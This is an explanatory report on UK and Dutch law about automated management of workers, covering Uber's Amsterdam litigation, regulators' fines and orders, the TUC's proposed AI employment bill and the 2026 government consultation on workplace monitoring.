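Drivers have tested the right to challenge an account closure most thoroughly in the Netherlands, because Uber's European company is in Amsterdam. Worker Info Exchange brought three linked cases on behalf of mostly British drivers against Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, and the other two concerned access to data.

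Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of its risk team then reviewed each case, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that the decisions were not solely automated because two employees had to agree on them, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*.

The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The review team worked in Kraków, and Uber had not heard the drivers' side. Uber could not point to any case in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Both courts considered the same two-person procedure, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that it made a difference. This supports the ICO's advice to record what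 reviewers do.

Beyond dismissal, the judges found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud could all count as automated decision-making, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*. The companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade fraud checks. The court found withholding the information disproportionate given how automated dismissal affects people, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer.

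The drivers then had to enforce the ruling. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with it and awarded €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that daily rate, €584,000 covers 146 days of delay. Two drivers, supported by a union and a non-profit, still had not received an adequate explanation more than two and a half years after the first judgment.

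These judgments do not bind British courts, although they interpreted wording that was also in British law at the time. Under the new British rules, they are mainly useful as an example of what a judge may require before accepting that a human made the decision.

### Faces and fingerprints

Britain's best-known claim over an automated check relied on equality law. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his account in 2021 after the company said his selfies did not match the photograph on file. He alleged that the facial-recognition checks were racially discriminatory. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded his tribunal case, and Uber failed to have it struck out.

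Uber settled with Manjang in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. It said its checks included human review and denied that automated facial verification had caused him to lose access. Because the parties settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or whether the couriers' status entitled them to bring such a claim, and the case set no precedent for other couriers.

In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 sites. It found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when it could have used ID cards or fobs. Serco had not offered staff a clear alternative, and they were in a weak position to refuse. The ICO gave the organisations three months to destroy biometric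 data that they had no legal duty to keep.

The order did not depend on anyone's employment status or on proof that the scanner had made a mistake. It is also relevant to the new rule about special category data. A platform that wants software alone to lock couriers out after a failed face check may need the couriers' explicit consent, which has little value if they lose the work by refusing.

### Uber's cases in 2026

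Samir's situation is similar to one for which the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The authority found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, such as allegedly taking unnecessary detours, and had permanently closed some accounts over persistently low ratings. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

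Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that software never made the final decision to close an account permanently. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have affected many more people. A driver can also lose a week's income through a temporary suspension.

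The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. So a group complaint can lead to serious penalties, but this one took six years, and the appeal is still pending. None of the money goes to the drivers, who would need to claim compensation separately.

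In September, Worker Info Exchange's international foundation filed a claim against Uber in Amsterdam, seeking compensation for a much larger group of drivers in seven countries, including Britain (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The foundation alleges that Uber's software unlawfully sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without meaningful human involvement, and that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis. The group would include anyone who has driven at least one trip in those countries since 1 December 2020.

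The economics consultancy Oxera used trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests to make a preliminary estimate of their losses. In its UK sample, 66.7 per cent of drivers lost income, and those drivers lost an average of £5,337 a year, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ. If the other third broke even, the average loss across the sample would be about £3,560, or less if some of them gained. No court has tested these figures.

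The foundation relies on the EU's Article 22, which still prohibits most solely automated decisions with significant effects. It argues that EU law applies because Uber's European company is established in the Netherlands. If the court agrees, Uber's British drivers could rely on a stronger rule in Amsterdam than the one Parliament has left them in UK law, but a courier whose company handles data only in Britain could not do the same.

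### Is existing law enough?

Ministers describe the present legal framework as a "strong foundation" that employers do not always understand or apply consistently. There is a good case for this view. Data protection law covers the self-employed, applies to software that uses no AI, and requires a company to justify monitoring before anyone suffers harm. The ICO was able to stop Serco's scans without new legislation, and the Amsterdam judges recognised that a human review was only a token one. On this view, Samir mainly needs a company that follows the law and a regulator that enforces it.

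Workers may be unable to find out about automated decisions or contest them. The ICO's engagement with more than 30 employers found that they often rely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. An employer that does not recognise solely automated decisions when hiring may also miss them elsewhere. Campaigners have accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

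Better enforcement would not answer the objection that individual data rights serve a workforce badly. Suppose the fraud software wrongly flags 1 per cent of day drivers and 4 per cent of night drivers, because roadworks close more streets at night. With 500 drivers in each group, it would wrongly flag 5 day drivers and 20 night drivers. Each of the 25 could obtain their own file, but no file would show that night drivers were four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The company could easily calculate this, but Samir has no general right to make it do so.

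Drivers can overcome this by combining their data, as they did for the Oxford study of Uber's pay, so it is too strong to object that individual rights have no collective use. But the drivers needed outside help, and the study covered only a small share of Uber's workforce. Sixty pickers in a warehouse with no union are unlikely to manage the same.

Access rights also come too late to influence a system's design. Data protection law gives workers no right to negotiate over new software, and the rules on formal staff consultation cover only employees. The proposals for new rights mostly try to fill this gap.

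British law also makes it harder than Dutch law to seek compensation for a whole group. A non-profit can bring a data protection claim for people who instruct it, but Parliament has not let it sue for people who have not. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users because it sought the same compensation for each of them without proving what any individual had suffered. A thousand drivers in Samir's position would normally each have to sign up to a claim.

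## What new rules have reviews of AI at work proposed?

Since 2021, union lawyers and parliamentary groups have drawn up several sets of rules that would make employers assess, explain and discuss the software they use to manage people. The most detailed is a bill the TUC published in April 2024. It would cover decisions managers make with help from AI, whereas the safeguards in data protection law apply only when software decides alone. Parliament has passed none of these proposals. The last Conservative government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, and Labour consulted on its own options in 2026.

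### What the law lacked in 2021

The TUC asked two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, whether the law could cope with AI at work. In *Technology Managing People*, Allen and Masters (2021) concluded that the law offered some protection. An employer that relies on software to dismiss someone still has to act fairly, and judges expect employers to use their contractual powers rationally and in good faith. But people can enforce these protections only if they know what happened. A job applicant can sue over a biased tool, for example, but may never learn that the employer used one. Data protection claims can't be brought in employment tribunals, which are relatively cheap and accessible. And no law required employers to bargain with unions over AI.

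One of their 17 recommendations was a right for employees and workers not to suffer any detriment, including dismissal, because an employer had processed inaccurate data. This might have let Samir, the driver whose app closed his account over detours, bring a tribunal claim even if he is a worker rather than an employee. But his location data were accurate, because he did take the detours, so he would have had to argue that the fraud label was itself inaccurate data.

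The TUC turned most of the recommendations into campaign demands in March 2021. Its *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution* (2021) called for "data reciprocity", a right for workers to collect and combine workplace data, so that a union could look for patterns that one person's data would not show. It also said self-employed people should benefit from its proposals as far as possible, although many were written for employees and workers.

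In November 2021, the APPG on the Future of Work, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, similarly concluded in *The New Frontier* that the problems fell into gaps between data protection, labour and equality law. The journalist James Bloodworth told the group about a job where managers set targets based on how fast other people were supposedly working. He could not check whether anyone had really worked that fast, and could have lost his job for missing the targets.

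The group proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require companies and public bodies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before buying or using a system with significant effects on work. They would identify the people it might affect, analyse the risks, change the design where necessary and keep checking once the system was running. Workers would have the right to a full explanation, including the assessment, and the right to be "involved" in design. Unions could exercise both rights for members who gave permission.

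The Act would cover algorithms in general, so an employer could not avoid it by showing that its software was too simple to count as AI. It would also rely more on regulators than on individual claims. The group proposed strengthening the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the ICO and other regulators work together, and letting it suspend systems. A regulator could then stop a harmful system without waiting for a worker to sue. The group did not estimate what the assessments would cost employers, and ministers did not have to reply to its proposals because it was an informal body.

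### What MPs heard about Amazon and Royal Mail

Select committees can expect a government reply to their reports, and two published reports covering AI at work in 2023. The Commons business committee had heard witnesses on the subject in November 2022, when an Amazon executive acknowledged that the company could fire an employee who had three productivity flags on its system. Amazon later wrote that his answer was not fully correct, and the committee told the company it was dissatisfied with discrepancies in its evidence. MPs also learned that Royal Mail managers had used data from postal workers' handheld devices to discipline them and had posted comparisons of their speeds on workplace notice boards.

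A GMB official described a survey of 1,500 members in which 32 per cent said surveillance was harming their mental health. The figure was close to 50 per cent among members who knew their employer managed them by algorithm. The gap does not prove that algorithms caused the extra harm, since people who already feel under pressure may be more likely to find out how their employer measures them.

The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023) asked the government to require impact assessments for new workplace technology. It also recommended giving workers a right to be consulted and notified whenever technology would monitor them or significantly change their work. The notice would have to explain in plain English what the technology was and how it would affect them. The committee did not say who would enforce these duties, but the law firm Trowers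 & Hamlins notes that the committee also asked ministers to consult on an enforceable code of practice.

MPs suggested adding the new duties to a data protection bill then before Parliament. The renamed Business and Trade Committee published the government's reply in July 2023, in *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023). The bill fell at the 2024 election, and its replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, created neither duty.

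The Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted employers to obtain workers' consent to monitoring, according to Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee*. Personnel Today reports that it also asked the ICO to turn its draft monitoring guidance into a code for companies that design or operate connected devices at work. Consent is a weak safeguard when workers could lose their jobs for refusing, which was part of the ICO's later objection to Serco's face scans. The business committee's proposed right to consultation avoids this problem because employers would owe it to all workers, though they could still overrule workers after consulting them.

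### Why ministers relied on regulators

Ministers had already chosen a different approach in their March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Ministers did not put the principles into law. CMS's *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable* (2024) explains that regulators such as the ICO were to develop measures as they saw fit.

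This approach suits a field such as finance, which has a powerful regulator, but work has no regulator of that kind. The ICO deals with data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission with discrimination and the Health and Safety Executive with accidents and stress, while most people who want to enforce an employment right must go to a tribunal. The principles gave a rejected applicant or a dismissed driver no new claim to bring there. Kate Bell of the TUC called the white paper "dismal" and said the government had not given regulators the resources they needed, according to Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms*.

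The government confirmed in early 2024 that it had no current plans for AI legislation, according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* (2024). But Taylor Wessing quotes ministers as saying that every country would eventually need to legislate once it understood the risks better. For work, the immediate result was guidance on buying and using AI responsibly in recruitment and personnel management.

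Backbenchers have tried to go further. The Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced a bill on AI and workers' rights in May 2023, but it made no progress. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a general AI bill that would create a new authority to coordinate regulators. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies that bill as applying mainly to government. Neither bill has become law, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 contains no duties specific to AI.

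### How the TUC's bill would work

The TUC set up a taskforce in September 2023 and had Allen and Masters draft a bill. Its advisers included unions, academics, the CIPD and the trade association techUK, though not all of them necessarily endorsed the text. At the bill's launch, Allen and Masters said that many people had argued for controls on AI at work but nobody had done the "heavy lifting" of drafting them (Computer Weekly).

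Most of the duties in the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) depend on whether a decision is "high-risk". To count as high-risk, a decision must be made or supported by an AI system, be taken by an employer or its agent about an employee, worker or jobseeker, and be capable of having legal or similarly significant effects. The bill presumes that 12 kinds of activity are high-risk, including recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal, and an employer that disagreed would have to prove otherwise.

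The bill would still apply when a person is involved in a decision, so a manager who adjusts an AI ranking before awarding bonuses would be making a high-risk decision. The drafters also include a supermarket system that sets shifts from footfall and the weather, even though it uses no data about staff. But they exclude simple automation, such as filtering a spreadsheet. The clocking-in machine that docks fifteen minutes' pay for lateness would therefore fall outside the bill, whereas the Accountability for Algorithms Act could have covered it.

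An employer that wanted to use AI for high-risk decisions would have to do the following:

- **Assess the risks** before starting and at least every 12 months afterwards, setting out the system's purpose, logic and data, and the dangers to people's rights.
- **Consult** affected staff at least a month before starting, and again every year. It would share the assessment with them and also consult a recognised union or elected representatives.
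- **Keep a register** of its systems that workers and jobseekers could read.
- **Explain** a harmful decision in writing, free of charge, within 28 days of a request.
- **Reconsider** the decision on request, using a trained person with the power to change it, normally also within 28 days.

The yearly assessment would partly make up for the limits of individual data rights. The employer would have to examine how often the system was wrong and how it affected groups that equality law protects, such as women and disabled people. It would not have to compare day drivers with night drivers, because night work is not a protected characteristic.

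The drafters give the example of a warehouse that uses AI to flag unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks 10 per cent of the alerts against CCTV and compares the rate of false alarms between groups. This is a sensible method for a large site, but a warehouse with 200 alerts would check only 20, too few to tell whether the system treats one group worse than another.

The employer would have to consult representatives with the aim of reaching agreement, but could go ahead without agreement. If the employer skipped a step, an affected person could go to an employment tribunal within six months, and the employer would have to show that it had complied. The tribunal could award compensation, up to a maximum that the drafters left blank. Unions could also request anonymised data about their members that the employer uses for AI decisions.

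The bill would protect employees from their first day against dismissal based on unfair reliance on AI. Other workers would not have this protection, so Samir could demand an explanation and a human review but could not claim unfair dismissal. The bill would also ban high-risk uses of emotion recognition that harm staff or applicants, and give employees a right to ignore messages outside working hours.

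### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a hotel chain buys an AI tool to screen applications for 50 jobs. A thousand men and a thousand women apply. The tool passes 250 men and 150 women to a recruiter and rejects the other 1,600 people. One of those rejected is Nadia, who spent three years out of work caring for her children.

Recruitment is on the list of high-risk activities, so the chain would have to assess the tool before using it. Consultation would probably add little. The bill requires the chain to consult workers and employees whom the decisions may affect, but not jobseekers, and a tool that screens only outside applicants may not affect any workers or employees.

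Nadia could look for the tool in the chain's register, but the chain would have three months after first using the tool to add it. If she applied in the first round, it might not be listed yet.

She could still ask for an explanation within three months of learning about the decision. She should do this before asking for a human review, because the chain would not have to explain a decision it had already reconsidered. If she asked for an explanation a week after her rejection, then requested a review as soon as she received it, and each took 28 days, she would have the result nine weeks after her rejection. The chain might have filled the jobs by then.

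The section on human review also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It excuses employers from reconsidering a decision if explaining that decision is not reasonably practicable. Read literally, this would exempt the most opaque tools, whose decisions most need human review.

The biggest change would come if Nadia claimed sex discrimination. At present, a claimant must first produce evidence from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place, and the employer must then disprove it. Nadia knows she was rejected, but not that the tool passed 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women. Under the bill, the chain would have to prove from the outset that it had not discriminated. If the tool put women at a disadvantage by marking down career gaps, the chain would have to justify that practice.

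If the chain could not prove this, it would have one more defence. It would have to show three things:

- it did not create or modify the tool
- it audited the tool for discrimination at every stage of its development before using it
- it had monitored safeguards in place afterwards

A chain would probably lose this defence if it retrained the tool on its own past recruits, because that would modify the tool, or if it bought the tool for a different purpose. But a chain that met all the conditions could defeat Nadia's claim against it even if the tool had discriminated against her. The drafters accepted this to reward employers that check what they buy, and they left open possible claims against others in the supply chain. To audit every stage, an employer would need detailed information from the supplier, including about its training data, and a large chain could get this much more easily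 than a single hotel.

The bill would also protect a recruiter from personal liability for discrimination if they had relied on the tool "to any extent". This is meant to put responsibility on the employer that chose the system. But in one of the drafters' examples, a manager is not liable because the tool was one of five factors behind a dismissal. The rule would therefore give a prejudiced manager a reason to consult the software before dismissing someone.

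### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Main duties | Who would hold the rights | Who would enforce them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUC legal report and manifesto, 2021 | Explain high-risk decisions, offer human review, consult unions | Mainly employees, workers and job applicants | Tribunals and regulators | No law; led to the TUC's 2024 bill |
| Accountability for Algorithms Act, 2021 | Assess algorithms before use, act on the results, involve workers | Workers, and unions with members' permission | Regulators acting jointly, with power to suspend a system | No law |
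| AI white paper, 2023 | Regulators apply five principles | No new individual rights | Existing regulators | Government policy, without legislation |
| Commons business committee, 2023 | Assess new technology, consult and notify workers | Workers | Not specified | No law |
| Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2023 | Obtain consent to monitoring | Monitored staff | ICO, possibly with the safety regulator | ICO guidance, but no code |
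| TUC bill, 2024 | Assess, consult, register, explain and reconsider | Employees, workers and jobseekers | Employment tribunals | No government backing |

### The arguments over a dedicated law

The Conservative government argued mainly that legislation would be premature. Ministers agreed that it would eventually be necessary, so they disagreed with the TUC mostly about timing. Waiting lets lawmakers see which harms are common, and a statute from 2021 would have come before the chatbots that many personnel departments now use. But employers keep buying systems in the meantime, and a system is harder to change once it runs every shift than while it is still on order. The TUC's bill is meant to address both concerns. It would require ministers to review its definitions every two years and would delay most of its duties until two years after it passes.

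Supporters of the existing approach can also point to data protection and equality law, which apply whatever tool an employer uses. The TUC complained in *The AI Bill Project* (2024) that Britain had no AI-related laws, but that is true only of laws written specifically for AI. The barrister Helen Mountfield gave the all-party group a better reason for reform. She said that the Equality Act generally imposes no duty on employers or software designers to think about discrimination in advance, so the law mostly acts after somebody has suffered harm.

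Businesses worry that new duties would discourage them from using AI. According to evidence given to the business committee, 68 per cent of large companies had adopted it, but only 15 per cent of small ones. Neil Ross of techUK cited Deloitte research suggesting that AI could raise labour productivity by 25 per cent by 2035. Amazon told the MPs that its robots had reduced walking and injuries, and that computer vision helped staff with poor sight to do jobs they could not otherwise have done. The present government is also enthusiastic about AI, and its consultation on workplace monitoring repeats the Chancellor's ambition for Britain to adopt it faster than any other G7 country.

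These benefits are a reason to keep the rules light, but not evidence that consultation would prevent them. Ross told MPs that the most productive systems were expensive and hard to use, and that Britain had a shortage of digital skills. He suggested grants and tax credits to encourage adoption. Supporters of new rules also argue that consultation can improve a system. In a survey cited by the all-party group, 49 per cent of members of the shopworkers' union Usdaw thought more consultation would lead to better design. That is an opinion, and nobody in these reviews compared the performance of systems introduced with and without consultation.

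The cost would depend heavily on the size of the employer. If 5 per cent of the hotel chain's rejected applicants asked for a human review and each review took 15 minutes, the chain would spend 20 hours on 80 reviews. The assessment and audit would cost about the same for one vacancy as for 50. The bill would let ministers exempt employers with fewer than ten employees from most of its paperwork, but a business with 12 would have to do all of it.

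Developers told the all-party group that detailed explanations could expose trade secrets or help workers manipulate a system. The group proposed giving workers a clear account of each decision and showing sensitive details only to regulators. This is reasonable for most workplace tools. An employer does no harm by telling applicants that it wants a forklift licence, for example, and if it cannot safely reveal its criteria, it may have chosen bad ones.

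Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect, who supports stronger rules, told the MPs that the problem to fix was management practice and how employers apply the technology. That argument counts against a law limited to AI. If an employer can avoid the TUC's bill by replacing a trained model with a list of fixed rules, staff may face the same targets and warnings without any of the new rights. The all-party group's wider definition is better here, though it would need a threshold that excludes ordinary spreadsheets.

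IPPR has since argued that workers need a say over AI because a few firms and their shareholders could otherwise capture the gains. The TUC's bill would give no say to many of the people whom software manages most closely. Marek, the parcel courier with a substitution clause, counts as self-employed under the present test, so his company would not have to consult him, explain its decisions or reconsider them. He would gain those rights only if the government's proposed changes to employment status made him a worker.

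## What did the 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring propose?

On 8 July 2026 the government put forward three options for workplace monitoring: a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate with staff representatives, and guidance without legal force. Ministers expressed no preference and said they might do nothing. Only the legal duty would keep the promise Labour made before the 2024 election.

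### How the pledge became one option among three

Labour promised that employers proposing to introduce surveillance technology would, "at a minimum", have to consult and negotiate with trade unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union, "with a view to agreement". Any existing collective agreement on surveillance would stand. The TUC quoted the pledge in full in its response to the consultation. Ministers restated the pledge in their foreword but left out "at a minimum" and the protection for collective agreements.

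The CWU had raised the issue at Labour's National Policy Forum before the election. In September 2025, Lord Leong, answering a parliamentary question for the government, still called consultation and negotiation a commitment (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2025). But the British Retail Consortium (BRC), which represents shops and had been talking to the government since that summer, says the original plan was to present the statutory code as the lead proposal. A code cannot oblige an employer to consult anyone, so the pledge was apparently at risk before the options were public. The duty would also need a new Act of Parliament. Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* notes that the reform is not part of the Employment Rights Act 2025.

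Ministers replaced Labour's term "surveillance" with the milder "monitoring", but the government defines it broadly. The definition covers GPS trackers, keystroke logging, fingerprint scanners, heart-rate monitors, driver-facing cameras and software that scores performance. It would include a clocking-in machine that docks pay for lateness, which the TUC's 2024 bill leaves out, but might not include a supermarket scheduling system that the bill covers, because that system uses no information about workers. Legislation on monitoring could therefore miss some software that manages people at work.

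### The eight principles

The UK government set out eight principles of good practice, with an example of each, and intends to apply them whichever option it chooses.

| Principle | The government's example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and rationale | Say whether cameras in vans are there for road safety, cheaper insurance or checks on performance |
| Transparency and understanding | Explain the system in a short summary or a team briefing as well as in a privacy notice |
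| Worker engagement and voice | Try the system with a group of staff and adjust it after hearing from them |
| Fairness and equality | Check whether scores put part-time or disabled staff at a disadvantage |
| Necessity, proportionality and privacy | Use anonymised or combined figures to follow overall productivity |
| Human oversight and accountability | Have a manager look at the context before acting on a warning, and let staff appeal |
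| Dignity and wellbeing | Hold regular forums with representatives on workload and stress |
| Accuracy, reliability and review | Agree dates with representatives for checking whether the system still works |

Stephanie Lees, a data protection lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, says the principles map closely onto the UK GDPR. They do on purpose, transparency, necessity and accuracy, but the examples go further on fairness. An employer that followed them would compare how its software treats different groups. Samir, the driver whose app closed his account for fraud, has no general right to make his company do this. Three of the examples also involve staff or their representatives directly, which the law rarely requires at present.

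The government supports its case for involving workers with research by the polling company Gallup, which found that business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. But engagement here means how committed people feel to their jobs, and business success may itself make people feel more committed. The research doesn't show whether consulting staff about monitoring tools such as keystroke loggers has any benefit.

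The questionnaire also contains a mistake that will make the answers harder to interpret. It asks people to choose the two most important principles, but its list puts privacy under the seventh principle instead of the fifth.

### A statutory code and its 25 per cent

The business secretary could issue the code under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, with Parliament's approval. It would turn the principles into official standards, accompanied by more detailed guidance. Nobody could sue an employer simply for ignoring the code, but a tribunal hearing a claim, such as unfair dismissal, would take it into account where relevant. If the claim succeeded and the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code, the tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25 per cent.

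The government gives the example of an employer that introduces keystroke logging to assess productivity without clearly explaining the purpose, how it will use the data or how staff can raise concerns. The employer later relies on the data to dismiss someone.

Suppose that person is Ruth, an employee who handles insurance claims from home. She spends half her day on the phone to customers and types little while she listens. Her employer dismisses her for low activity, she wins an unfair dismissal claim, and the tribunal awards her £12,000 for lost earnings. If the insurer departed from the code, the tribunal could add up to £3,000. It would add £1,200 if it chose 10 per cent, and nothing if it thought the insurer had a good reason for the departure.

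The code would do little to deter the insurer. If it dismissed 20 people on the basis of keystroke data and two of them won £12,000 each at a tribunal, the adjustment would cost it at most £6,000, or £300 per dismissal.

Tom does the same job as Ruth but is a limb (b) worker. If the insurer stops giving him work because of his keystroke count, he cannot claim unfair dismissal, so there is no award to increase. If arthritis slowed his typing and he won a disability discrimination claim, a 25 per cent increase on an award of £8,000 would add £2,000. Even then, the increase is doubtful, because section 207A of the 1992 Act, which provides for it, refers to claims by employees. The government accepts that people without employee status may benefit less from a code.

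Section 207A also applies only to codes that deal wholly or mainly with procedures for resolving disputes. This is probably why the government makes dispute resolution the code's primary aim and asks whether to draft it so that Section 207A applies. A code focused on how to choose and design monitoring tools might be more useful to employers, but it could lose the adjustment.

### A duty to consult and negotiate

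Under the second option, employers would have to consult and negotiate with a union or elected representatives before adopting monitoring technology. Acas defines consultation as talking and listening, and negotiation as discussion that aims at a documented agreement. Employers would have to do this early enough for it to influence the outcome. The process would not require agreement in all cases, and the employer would remain responsible for deciding what technology to use. The rules on collective redundancies already work this way.

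Existing consultation duties are narrower. They cover particular subjects, such as health and safety, or apply only if staff make a valid request for a formal consultation agreement.

Ministers could choose a light version, in which the employer provides information, invites comments and records how it considered them. A stronger version would specify what information the employer must provide, set a minimum period and require both sides to negotiate.

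Before the insurer installed anything, representatives could point out that counting keystrokes would leave out half of Ruth's job. They might suggest counting settled claims instead, or using team totals. If the insurer insisted on its plan, what happened next would depend on how ministers wrote the law. The questionnaire lists five possible answers, from letting the employer proceed after discussing the concerns to forbidding it to proceed without agreement in specified high-risk cases. The last would give representatives a veto in those cases, which is more than Labour promised.

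The duty would create a claim over the failure to consult, even if nobody had lost a job, but it would not increase Ruth's compensation for her dismissal. The government mentions protective awards, which tribunals can make to each affected employee when a company skips redundancy consultation, but it suggests no amount for monitoring. If a tribunal awarded a week's pay of £500 to each of 200 staff, the insurer would owe £100,000, which is a much stronger reason to follow the rules than a possible £6,000 under the code.

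### Guidance, or no intervention

Guidance would be the quickest and cheapest option. The government could write separate versions for warehouses, call centres and home workers, and update them as the tools changed. The consultation also presents guidance as a possible first stage, which would produce evidence about whether to legislate later.

The weakness of guidance is that employers could ignore it. Even the BRC, which represents employers, says guidance would give rogue employers little incentive to change, and the government concedes much the same.

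| | Before the insurer installs the logger | Ruth, who wins £12,000 | Tom, who loses his work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory code | It should explain the logger and involve staff | Up to £15,000 | Nothing more, unless he wins another claim |
| Duty to consult | It must consult and negotiate | £12,000, with a separate remedy if it skipped consultation | A say, if the duty covers workers |
| Guidance | It can read advice on what to do | £12,000 | Nothing more |
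| No intervention | Existing law only | £12,000 | Nothing more |

The government says doing nothing is "a legitimate outcome" if the evidence does not show a clear problem. This is a reasonable test for new regulation, but it favours inaction when the evidence is poor. Estimates of how many employers monitor staff vary widely. Workers cannot report monitoring they don't know about, so employers that keep quiet about their software make the problem look smaller.

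### When software changes by updates

Consultation law usually deals with a single event, such as a factory closure, but monitoring tools often arrive in stages. Suppose a delivery firm buys software in January that tracks its vans to plan routes. In April, an update adds a report on how long each van stands still. In July, another update scores each driver's braking. In October, managers start using the scores in appraisals. The firm's duties would depend on which trigger ministers chose.

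| Possible trigger | When the firm must consult |
|---|---|
| Any new system | January |
| High-risk systems only, such as continuous tracking | January |
| A significant change in purpose or in the use of results | October, and possibly April or July |
| Use in assessing performance, discipline, pay or dismissal | October, or July if a braking score counts as an assessment |
| A request from a set share of staff | Whenever enough people ask |

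Requiring consultation only on new systems would miss the change that matters most to drivers, while requiring it on every update would be unworkable. The government asks whether to limit consultation to one, three or six months. If a supplier issued an update every month and each consultation took three months, the firm would always have three under way.

A trigger based on use avoids this problem, because managers decide for themselves when to put a score into an appraisal. But the consultation would come after the firm had bought the software, and the CWU wants it before employers make final decisions on buying or introducing a system. Ministers could combine two triggers, one for new systems and one for use in decisions about individuals. The delivery firm would then consult two or three times in the year.

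The government also warns that employers might stop just short of a definition's threshold to escape the duty. For example, a firm might call the braking score "coaching" while its managers still considered it in appraisals.

### Small firms

A plumbing business with 12 staff and trackers in its vans probably has no personnel department or elected staff representatives. Under the stronger version of the duty, it would have to organise an election before negotiating. Under the light version, the owner could explain the trackers at a meeting, ask for comments and write down the decision, which might take an hour. The stronger version makes more sense for an insurer with hundreds of staff and its own lawyers.

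Two other options in the questionnaire would spare small firms by excluding most of their workers. One would apply the duty only where an employer recognises a union, although Labour's pledge expressly covered workplaces without one. The other would apply it only if a set share of staff requested it. If ministers copied the current rules on staff consultation, which require at least 15 people to make a request, staff in firms with fewer than 15 people could never make a valid one. In a firm with 50 employees, 30 per cent would have to sign.

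### Platform workers without representatives

The government says that monitoring significantly affects platform workers but that a duty to consult would be hard to apply to them. They work separately, so they find it harder to join a union or choose representatives. Ministers point instead to the safeguards in data protection law, but those give these workers no say in how monitoring systems are designed.

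Balloting riders is difficult in practice, but less so than it sounds. A platform that can send a rider an offer within seconds can also send every rider a ballot paper, and an independent body could count the votes. Deciding who may vote is harder, since one rider may work every day and another may have made a single delivery months ago. A rule based on recent work, such as ten deliveries in the past three months, would settle most cases.

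Legal status is a bigger obstacle. The government offers three options for who should have the right to be consulted: employees, employees and limb (b) workers, or "all non-self-employed individuals exposed to WMT, regardless of employment status". Even the widest option excludes the self-employed. Marek, the parcel courier with a substitution clause, would therefore have no right to be consulted under any of them unless the separate proposals on employment status made him a worker.

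### What an employer risks by not consulting

The government says remedies could focus on making employers follow the procedure and need not prevent them from adopting the technology. However, one option in the questionnaire would require employers to suspend or delay a system until they have consulted properly. The other options are an order to provide information, financial penalties or compensation, and referral to a regulator.

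Suspension would give an employer the best reason to consult in time, because it would be paying for software it could not use. But it would be a poor remedy for a tool that warns staff about dangerous machinery, since they would lose that protection. Compensation avoids this problem, but a large company may treat it as a business expense. A tribunal case can also take so long that the system becomes part of daily work before anyone rules on it. Ministers could reserve suspension for tools used in decisions about discipline, pay or dismissal, where staff lose little if the software stops for a few weeks.

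### The European rules for platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), already contains detailed rules on algorithmic management. They apply to everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed. Unlike the British safeguards, they cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them.

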